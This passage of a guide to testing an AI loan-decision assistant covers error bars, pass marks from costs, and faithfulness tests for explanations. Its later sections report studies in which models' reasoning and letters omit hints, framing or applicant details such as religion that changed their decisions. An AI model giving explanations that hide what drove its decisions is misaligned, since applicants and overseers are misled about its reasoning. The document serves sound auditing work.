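| 200 files, 12 officers, 1 run | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 2.4 |

The first test has only three officers, so they account for 81% of the variance, even though officers vary less than anything else on the list. Running the assistant five times on every file or doubling the number of files barely changes the standard error.

The number of officers can determine whether the assistant passes. If the pass mark is 80 and the average score is 85, the 95% confidence interval with three officers is 77.5 to 92.5, which includes failing scores. With twelve officers, the interval narrows to 80.3 to 89.7.

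If 12 officers each score all 200 summaries, they produce 2,400 ratings, four times as many as three officers would. The lender can get almost the same precision from 600 ratings by having each of the 12 score 50 summaries, with three scores per summary. The standard error is still 2.4, because differences in how generously officers score are averaged over 12 people instead of three.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) proved in *CyclicJudge* that this kind of rotation is the best way to allocate a fixed number of calls to a panel of judge models. They tested it with five models, each of which also served as a judge. On a set of 80 conversations, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated tests. Rotating the judges cut this to 20% with the same number of calls. But rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, because the results are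 compared with the panel's own average.

The formula also assumes that the officers are a sample from a larger group. If the lender employs only 12 officers, includes them all in the test and wants to know only what they think, their average generosity is part of what it is measuring. The officer term then drops out of the formula, and the standard error falls to about 1.6.

### Why the usual error bar is too short

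Many testers calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the files' average scores by the square root of the number of files. For the lender's first test, that gives 1.7 instead of 3.8. This method doesn't account for the officers' generosity, because a generous officer raises every file's score equally and so doesn't change the differences between files.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications, rating the safety of AI responses and rating political ideology. More data makes the problem worse. If the lender tests 2,000 files with the same three officers, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.5, while the correct figure is 3.5. The lender would become much more confident in the average even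 though its accuracy had hardly improved.

A small pilot can show where the variation comes from before the lender pays for the full test. In Messing's safety application, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic test. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%. The lender's pilot should include most of its officers, even if each scores only a few files, because three officers reveal little about how much a dozen differ.

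### Comparing two versions of the assistant

Differences in how strictly the lender's officers score matter much less when the lender only wants to know whether a new version is better than the current one. Suppose a strict officer gives the current version 62 on average and the new one 65, a second officer gives them 70 and 73, and a generous one gives them 78 and 81. Their averages for each version differ by up to 16 points, but all three put the new version three points ahead. Each officer's strictness affects both averages equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes relative error, which can change the order of the things being compared, from absolute error, which also includes anything that moves all the scores up or down together.

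An officer's generosity cancels out of the comparison only if the officer is equally generous to both versions. An officer who dislikes long summaries will consistently mark down the wordier version. If the officers' preferences between the versions have a standard deviation of three points, a comparison by three officers has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, however many files they read.

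*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect in judge models, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the set of questions. Across 60 published claims, the median improvement was 0.28. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which added to the disagreement. But even with only the six current models as judges, one of the four sets of questions couldn't reach the usual standard of reliability with a single judge, however many questions Anand added.

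Showing a judge both answers and asking which was better removed nearly all of this disagreement. It also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The lender could have its officers compare the two versions' summaries side by side, in random order.

Repeated runs are also more useful in a comparison than in a test of one version. A hard file is hard for both versions, so much of the variation between files cancels too, but the variation between runs remains. Suppose the gap between the versions has a standard deviation of six points across files, each version's scores have a variance of 100 between runs, and the officers have no preference between the versions. With 200 files and one run of each version, the variance of the difference is 36/200 + (100 + 100)/200 = 1.18, which gives a standard error of 1.1. Five runs of each version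 reduce the variance to 0.38 and the standard error to 0.6.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on many benchmarks with answer keys and found that, when two models answered the same questions, the variation between runs usually exceeded the variation between questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models that had answered each problem once typically had to differ by eight percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging many answers to each problem reduced the required difference to between two and four points.

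The lender should check that its repeated runs produce new responses. In Anand's experiment, the software between the researcher and the models at first returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats. Without the identification number on each response, Anand could have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running 300 files five times each produces 1,500 results, but they provide less information than results from 1,500 different applicants would, because if the assistant misreads a file once, it will probably misread it again. An error bar calculated as if each result came from a different applicant would therefore be too narrow.

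Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same case, which is the case variance divided by the sum of the case and run variances. With the standard deviations above, it is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. If σ² is that sum, the average over *n* cases with *K* runs each has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*m*, the variance of an average over *m* independent results, gives the effective sample size:

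*m* = *nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

For the lender, *m* = 1,500/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 357. The 1,200 extra runs add as much precision as about 57 extra files would, and no number of runs could make the 300 files equivalent to more than 375. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, but treating all 1,500 results as independent would give 1.5.

The same correction applies to any test with related cases. A lender that creates 300 files by making five versions of each of 60 real applications effectively has closer to 60 cases than 300. The formulas for grouped questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) add a term for how much results in the same group vary together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects those formulas to models that estimate a separate effect for each group.

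Before approving the assistant, the lender needs to know how accurate it will be on new applicants' files, which won't be in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. With more runs, the lender can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as it likes. Generalized accuracy, which the lender needs here, has a larger margin of error because the test includes only some of the possible questions, so the lender may need new cases as well as more runs.

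Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that separately estimate the variation between questions and the variation between answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On one set, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other set, more of the variation was between answers to the same question. A lender would want more files in the first case and more runs on each file in the second. The statistical models rely on more assumptions than a simple average, but the lender can check some of them against the data.

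### More cases or more raters per case

A lender that can pay for 600 ratings could get three on each of 200 files or one on each of 600. Research on this choice seems contradictory at first. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

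*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. Its simulations compared two models, using patterns from five sets of human ratings on subjects such as toxic comments. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to tell the models apart, but only with a suitable measure and almost always with more than ten raters per item. According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), adding items helps most when the aim is to match the majority's answer, while adding raters per item helps most when it is to capture the range of opinion.

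The variance formula leads to a similar conclusion. If the lender rotates the same group of officers, a second opinion on an old file reduces only the error from officers' reactions to particular files, while an opinion on a new file also reduces the error from variation between files. New files therefore improve the precision of an average score more than second opinions do.

Having only a few opinions per file doesn't help the lender find contested files. Suppose 60% of qualified officers would approve an electrician's loan and 40% would decline it. Three officers chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, which makes her file look like a clear case. With ten officers, that happens less than 1% of the time. A sensible compromise is to get one or two opinions on most files and ten or more on a smaller set near the lending limit.

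The lender also has to record who gave each rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that earlier simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. When they accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. The 1,000 ratings in the earlier study may therefore be too few in practice. None of these studies used financial decisions, so the lender should take the exact numbers from its own pilot.

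### A pass mark from costs

The lender can use statistics to work out how accurately it has measured the error rate, but not to decide how many wrong decisions to accept. One way to set that limit is to compare the cost of errors with the cost of having a person check for them.

Suppose the lender estimates that an officer's full review costs $30. A wrong approval costs $6,000 on average in unpaid debt, and a wrong decline costs $600 in lost profit. If a share *p* of the assistant's recommendations are wrong and each error costs *L*, acting on them without review costs *pL* per file on average. With a review cost of *c*, skipping the review is cheaper when

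*p* < *c*/*L*

The error limit is 0.5% for approvals (30/6,000) and 5% for declines (30/600). The lender's current controls don't match these limits, because an officer signs off on every decline but nobody checks approvals, where the limit is ten times stricter.

The limits also depend on loan size. If a wrong approval of a $2,000 loan costs $700, the limit for those loans is 4.3%. The lender can therefore require stronger evidence for large loans, much as supervisors use risk tiers to require more for models that can do more damage.

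All of this assumes that a review catches every error. If officers catch only a share *d* of them, a review saves *dpL*, and the limit becomes *c*/(*dL*). If officers catch 60% of wrong approvals, the limit rises from 0.5% to 0.83%. The pass mark is easier only because the reviews are worse, so the lender should improve its reviews before it relaxes the limit. It can measure *d* by adding files with known errors to the officers' ordinary work.

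### How many correct decisions are enough

An assistant that makes no mistakes on 50 approvals could still have an error rate well above 0.5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *p* is about ln(20)/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate when the test finds no errors. With 50 error-free approvals, the bound is about 6%. The lender needs about 600 error-free approvals to lower it to 0.5%, and about 60 error-free declines for a bound of 5%. These are counts of recommendations, so if the assistant recommends approving 60% of applications, the lender needs about 1,000 files to get 600 approvals.

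A good assistant can easily fail such a strict test. If its true error rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, it has only a 55% chance of making no mistakes in 600 approvals. The lender can improve those odds by testing more files and allowing an error or two.

| Wrong approvals allowed | Approvals needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
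| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |

The lender has to choose a row before the test begins. If it starts with 600 approvals, finds an error and keeps adding files until the result looks acceptable, a bad assistant gets several chances to pass. Repeated runs can't replace additional files. At a correlation of 0.8, running 120 approvals five times provides about as much information as 143 independent approvals, which gives a bound of roughly 2%.

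The lender must also decide beforehand what counts as an error. If it accepts only "refer" on contested files like the electrician's, approving her counts as a wrong approval, even if several officers would have done the same.

Somebody has to read the 600 files to find the errors, which costs $18,000 at $30 each. A language model judge could do some of this work. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to use an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. The method measures the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labelled answers, then makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those rates. This is more practical for a limit of 5% than for one of 0.5%. A system at the 0.5% limit would make three errors in 600 files, while a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good approvals would raise about six false alarms, so an officer would still have to check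 each flagged file.

### What the cost calculation leaves out

The $600 cost of a wrong decline includes only the lender's loss. If the electrician gets her loan elsewhere at $440 a month instead of $400, she pays $2,400 more over five years. Adding her loss raises the cost of the error to $3,000, which lowers the limit from 5% to 1% and raises the number of clean declines needed from 60 to 300. If the lender leaves out customers' losses because it can't estimate every one, it treats them as zero, which is certainly too low.

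An average cost can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose 99 wrong approvals in 100 cost about $3,000 each and the hundredth, which lets in an organised fraud, costs $300,000. The average is still about $6,000, but half of it comes from a type of error so rare that a test with 600 approvals will probably contain no examples. Many errors may also occur at once. If tax forms change next year and the assistant reads the wrong box, it could approve hundreds of bad loans before anyone notices. The 3/*n* bound would not cover those loans, because it applies only to files like those in the test.

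For other failures, the limit shouldn't be based on costs. A lender can't justify declining applicants because of their race by showing that each decline costs it only $600, and it can't justify giving false reasons in its letters by showing that this saves money on reviews.

### Gates, referrals and results by group

The lender can leave unlawful and very costly failures out of the cost calculation and have them block the model's approval instead. They would work like the gates in GAUGE, which cap a score. A false reason in a letter could be one such failure.

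Passing a gate doesn't prove that the failure can't happen. If a test finds no false reasons in 600 letters, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.5%, or 50 applicants in every 10,000. The lender therefore also needs controls that work on every file, such as software that compares each figure in the letter with the application. An officer should confirm any failure before it blocks approval, because if a check wrongly flags 1% of good letters, a batch of 600 good letters has only a 0.2% chance of passing without a false alarm.

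When errors cluster in recognisable files, those files can be referred to a person. Suppose the assistant approves 1,000 applications. It is wrong on 8% of the 100 that are close to the lending limit and on 0.2% of the other 900. Overall it makes about ten errors, a rate of 1%, and fails the test. If it refers the 100 files instead, officers spend $3,000 reviewing them and prevent about $48,000 in losses, assuming they catch the errors. The error rate on the remaining approvals is well below the maximum allowed.

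*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does something similar for judge models. It uses human-labelled answers to work out how uncertain a judge can be before it should stop deciding. Above that limit, the judge searches the web for more information and passes the case to a person if that doesn't help. With high confidence, the error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen level, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones. A lender using this method also has to limit the share of files the assistant may refer, because an assistant that referred every file would make no errors but the lender would still be paying for a full review of each one.

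Finally, the lender needs separate results for different groups of applicants. Suppose a tenth of the approvals go to self-employed people, and 3.2% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. The overall error rate is then exactly 0.5%. A test with 600 approvals would include only about 60 self-employed applicants, and even if none of those approvals were wrong, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be 5%. To show that the assistant meets the limit for self-employed applicants, the lender needs 600 approvals from that group alone.

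Doing that for ten groups would take 6,000 approvals, and testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If the assistant's true error rate is exactly at the limit in all ten, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The lender can focus its testing on the groups where errors are most likely or most harmful. Sixty files without an error would not prove that the assistant works equally well for the self-employed. Until the lender has enough evidence about a small group, it can send that group's approvals to an officer.

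## Testing whether an explanation is true to the decision

A lender that blocks approval over false reasons needs to do more than read the letters to find them. The electrician's letter gave her short credit history as the reason, and an officer could have confirmed that history from her file. But the letter left out the $310 car payment that the assistant had counted twice.

The same decline could come with any of these explanations.

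| Explanation of the decline | True of the electrician? | True to the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Her credit history is short | Yes | No, it played no part |
| Her payments are 45% of her 2025 income | Yes | No, the assistant used the two-year average |
| Her payments are 44.8% of her two-year average income | No, they are 37.7% | Yes |

Only the last is a *faithful explanation*, meaning one that reports what actually produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly requires an explanation to represent the model's reasoning accurately. The last explanation is also the only one that is wrong about the electrician, and this makes it the most useful to her because she can spot the extra $310 and ask for a correction.

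A *plausible* explanation convinces a reader, and an officer in a hurry might accept any of the three. A *stable* explanation stays the same when the system runs again on the same case. If the assistant cited her credit history in all ten runs, the explanation would be stable, but her credit history might not have affected the decision.

The 2025 income figure is a *justification*, a reason that would support the decision whether or not the figure led to it. The lender could defend declining her on that ground because its policy lets an officer rely on the latest year. But if the lender looks no further than the justification, it won't find out that its assistant counts car loans twice.

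Explanations and justifications can both come after a decision, but *interpretability* is a property of the decision method itself. A method is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output. An officer can follow the rule "decline if payments exceed 40% of income", but nobody can follow a large language model in this way, because each word it writes depends on billions of numbers that have no readable meaning individually.

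### Attributions and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides a decision among the facts that went into it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it knows only the facts in the set *S*. The share of fact *i* is

φᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

over every order in which the facts could arrive, where *S* holds the facts that arrived before *i*.

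Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of approval. Replacing only the typical income with the electrician's lowers the chance to 50%, replacing only the debts lowers it to 60%, and replacing both lowers it to 20%. Adding her income first takes off 20 points, and then adding her debts takes off another 30. Adding her debts first takes off 10 points, and then adding her income takes off another 40. Averaged over the two orders, her income takes off 30 points and her debts 20, which add up to the full drop of 50.

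SHAP works on any model whose inputs the tester can change, but it needs many model calls. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, sampled only four orderings of 21 facts and replaced the facts left out with values from five typical applicants. That still took about 440 calls per loan, or 110,000 per model for the 250 loans they analysed.

Filling gaps this way can create files that no real person would submit. The method also works poorly when two facts carry much the same information, as a loan's risk grade and interest rate do. In the same study, a conventional credit model treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would repay, possibly because the grade had already accounted for the risk.

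An attribution also doesn't show applicants what to change. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes a sample conversation about a denied loan, in which an income of $28,000 contributes −0.25 to the decision. The reply describes the effect of a higher income only as a contribution that would "likely be less negative or even positive".

A counterfactual, such as "With an income of $49,500, you would have been approved," is more practical. It is valid if the stated change really alters the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would. Under the 40% rule, $49,500 meets both conditions for the electrician. An income of $90,000 would be valid but unhelpful because it is far higher than necessary, while $47,000 is close but would still lead to a denial. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that language models face a trade-off between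 validity and minimality when they write their own counterfactuals, so the lender should run each one through the model before putting it in a letter.

Even an accurate counterfactual can mislead. When the assistant counts the car payment twice, it approves the electrician only if she earns $58,800. A letter with that figure would be faithful to the system, but her two-year average of $52,500 is enough when the payment is counted once. The letter therefore also has to list the debts that the assistant counted.

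### Written reasoning and internal activations

Text that a language model writes before its recommendation can influence the recommendation, but a letter drafted afterwards can't. The lender can test the earlier text by editing it, for example by replacing "average income" with "2025 income", and letting the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same however the lender edits the text, the text probably had little influence on it.

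A model may be no better than an outsider at predicting its own decisions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A model trained on records of the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other did. Larger models may differ, but this result gives the lender no reason to treat a model's account of itself as inside knowledge.

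Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most conversational models chose between gambles more rationally, in the economist's sense, when asked for a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a longer explanation often made their choices less rational than asking for the short one. The lender should therefore test the assistant with the same request for reasons that it will use with customers.

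Another approach is to examine a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers passes to the next. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into words or named concepts. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools on behaviour whose causes they had established by experiment. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

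Claude Opus 4.8 then read conversations like this one and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually detected the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool gave a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is evidence that those activations mattered, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that they didn't. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) acknowledges that its own interventions could have missed information stored elsewhere or in another form. A lender that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

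### Planting an influence

A tester can't see what caused an ordinary answer, but can add a possible cause and check whether the explanation mentions it.

1. Record the model's answer to a question.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations mention the hint.

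Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* put six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer, so more detailed reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful.

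Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer to the hinted one. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They mentioned it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

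These rates depend heavily on the test. When Young replaced the grader, Claude Sonnet 4, with a mix of keyword matching and three other model judges, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. A vendor that advertises "90% faithful reasoning" should say which hints and which grader it used.

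Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short. The gap matters to a lender either way, because its customers read the letter and not the reasoning.

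Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. With three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it was incomplete.

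They also sampled more explanations for each question. With 16 tries, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but extra tries hardly helped with hints hidden in formatting or metadata. This is a fair objection to dismissing written reasoning altogether, but it helps the electrician less because she gets only one letter. If that letter omits the deciding factor, she can't act on that factor, whatever caused the omission.

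Newer models also leave influences out of their explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on decisions about whether to proceed with a deployment. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the models' rationales mentioned the framing. A changed number may be easier for the models to report than a changed tone.

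### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

The same idea works with details that already appear in loan applications. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one detail. They looked for details that changed the approval rate but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

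| Detail that raised approvals | Models affected | Increase in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

In one pair, the two versions differed only in one sentence about religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

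Across the whole religion test, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. That figure probably exaggerates the omission. The size of the effect and its statistical significance imply that about 355 decisions changed, roughly 224 in favour of the minority-religion version and 131 against it. If ordinary variation between runs caused 131 changes in each direction, religion caused only about 93, and there was no influence of religion to disclose in the rest. But even if every mention of religion came from those 93 pairs, the reasoning would still have left it out in about half of them.

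The models are older than those a lender would buy today, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other differences between the paired versions may have affected the direction of the results. The method can still help a lender find influences that nobody thought to look for in the letters. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details, the method detected 85% of these biases.

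### Changing the fact that the letter names

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to alter the fact it names and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the lender runs four versions of the electrician's file through the model ten times each.

| Version of the file | Declines in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 |
| Credit history extended to 12 years | 9 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 9 |
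| Car payment removed from the bank statements | 1 |

Her credit history wasn't the reason for the decision. Rerunning the unchanged file shows how often the decision changes without an edit, and adding an irrelevant sentence shows whether any edit would change it. The lender found the car payment's effect only because it also tested a fact that the letter hadn't mentioned.

This test can miss a real reason when there is more than one. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 60% and a recent bankruptcy, and either would lead to a decline. Correcting one leaves the other, so the decision never moves and neither fact seems to matter. The lender can use two scores to avoid this mistake:

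necessity = share of runs in which changing the fact changes the decision

sufficiency = share of runs in which the decision stays the same when the tester keeps that fact and hides the others

Here both facts would have low necessity but high sufficiency.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, measured both on 100 invented clients. A model read 18 facts about each client, picked one of 13 financial advisers and ranked the three facts it said had influenced it most. The researchers tested eight model settings, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The models' rankings of their three facts had an average correlation of 0.35 with each score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

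In about 58% of responses, at least one unnamed fact scored higher than the weakest named one. This comparison favors the unnamed facts because it sets the highest-scoring of 15 against the lowest-scoring of three named ones. Each score also comes from only three runs, so some unnamed facts will score higher by chance. In a second task, where there was usually at most one unnamed factor to compare, the rates were only 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. The modest correlations are better evidence that the models ranked their reasons poorly.

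The stated reasons were somewhat informative. In a check with two of the models, changing the first-named factor changed the output 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the second and 32% for the third. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. The share of its adviser responses that left out a fact with higher sufficiency fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting, although its ranking of the facts it named didn't improve as steadily.

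A model's reason may also be that something is missing, such as "no proof of current income". The lender can then add the missing item and run the file again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small models answering factual questions. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that was already there, so the lender should check the file before adding anything.

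In one set of 387 questions, Rastogi added either the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected option. Cases in which only the missing fact switched the model to that option outnumbered cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did by 3.57 to 1. Two other sets didn't clearly confirm this result. In one of them, the same irrelevant sentence shifted the model's choice towards an option more when the model had criticised that option than when it hadn't mentioned it. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester could have mistaken this effect for proof that the model's stated reason was its real one.

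Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, used a similar check on models that read company news and estimate the probability that a share will beat the market over three days. Kirtac deleted phrases from articles and measured how much the probability changed. Deleting negations, contrasting clauses, words about future guidance and numerical changes had the largest effects on the stronger models, though the paper doesn't report the sizes of these effects.

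The check measures which words influenced a score. It doesn't test written reasons, because these models produced only probabilities. Deleting "not" from "did not miss its target" also reverses the sentence's meaning, so a large change in the score mainly shows that the model handled the negation correctly.

### Predicting decisions on altered files

A good explanation should help people predict what the system will do with a slightly different case. To test this, the lender can show one group of officers the electrician's file and the assistant's decision, and show a second group the letter as well. Both groups then predict the assistant's decisions on altered versions, such as one with a longer credit history or a smaller car loan. If *a*₀ is the first group's accuracy and *a*₁ is the second group's, the share of errors that the letter removes is

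(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would remove a third of the errors. If the letter gives her credit history as the reason, officers who trust it will expect a longer history to help, and their accuracy may fall.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports this kind of test with language models as the predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them. The best models' explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. This is the strongest evidence here that models' stated reasons are useful, but the remaining errors mean a lender can't rely on them alone.

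A letter can improve officers' predictions in this test by reminding them of the lender's policy, even if it reveals nothing about the particular decision. The lender should therefore include altered files on which the assistant departs from the policy, such as those in which the same car loan appears in two documents.

### Comparing the reasons from repeated runs

Suppose the assistant declines the electrician in all ten runs, but six letters give her current income as the main reason and four give her credit history. All 45 pairs of runs agree on the decision, so a test that counts decision flips would find no problem, but only 21 pairs (47%) agree on the main reason.

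Some of this variation is only in the wording. When Pawar and colleagues let models name the influential client facts in their own words, the instability score between repeated queries was 0.929 (a lower score means the ranked reasons changed less). When the models had to choose from a fixed list of 18 names, the score fell to 0.235. A lender could likewise give its assistant a fixed list of reasons to make its letters easier to compare. But Pawar and colleagues point out that a model can keep giving the same reasons even when its decisions depend more on something else.

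Reasons that change between runs can still be faithful. One run may have used her current income while another counted the car loan twice, and each letter could be right about its own run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this is why a faithfulness test based on a single run is not definitive. Repeated tests show how the assistant tends to behave with a file, but they can't prove what happened in one past run. The lender should therefore never generate a letter from a new run.

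### Comparing stated reasons with attributions in credit models

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to predict loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of professional licences. They also asked the models whether each fact, such as a borrower's income, had a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction, and compared the answers with the direction that SHAP found in the models' actual predictions. The table shows how often the models' answers matched SHAP's when the models also gave a brief explanation.

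| Model | Loan repayment | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 29% |

Random guessing among the three options would give 33%. The loan task had only 12 facts, so each counted for about eight percentage points and the differences between models are uncertain.

The question may also have been ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" outcome was going bankrupt, so a model's answer that high profits were "positive" might have meant that they were good for the company. The researchers also asked about each fact in general, not about a particular decision. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these models describe their general tendencies inaccurately than that they would give false reasons for a particular loan decision.

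In the researchers' earlier loan study, Gemma-2-9B's explanation was that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values suggested that high ratios pushed its own predictions up. A credit officer would be unlikely to question the stated reason, because it is what the officer would have said. SHAP values can also be wrong, particularly with only four sampled orders, so the lender should check a mismatch like this by changing the ratio and running the file again.

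### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Taking the reason a language model gives as the actual reason for its decision depends on several assumptions. The inference is natural because people usually accept it from one another.

It assumes the reason is about this decision. A model trained on thousands of decline letters can produce a typical one using only one fact from the electrician's case that fits, such as her short credit history.

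It also assumes that the model has some access to what caused its output. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such access in the models they trained. Even a model that has the information may leave it out of its answer. In the hint tests, models often mentioned a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

Finally, "this is why" suggests that the reason was enough to determine the decision. It may have been one of several influences, and weaker than one the letter leaves out. The BNY results suggest that this is common.

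The stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis about the decision, and it is usually better than a random guess. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a workable standard for testing it: an explanation should mention a change to the input if, and only if, the change altered the decision. The lender can count both the influences a letter omits and the reasons it gives that had no effect. Reporting only the omissions would reward letters that list every fact in the file, while reporting only the reasons that had no effect would reward letters that give almost no reasons.

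### The case for interpretable models

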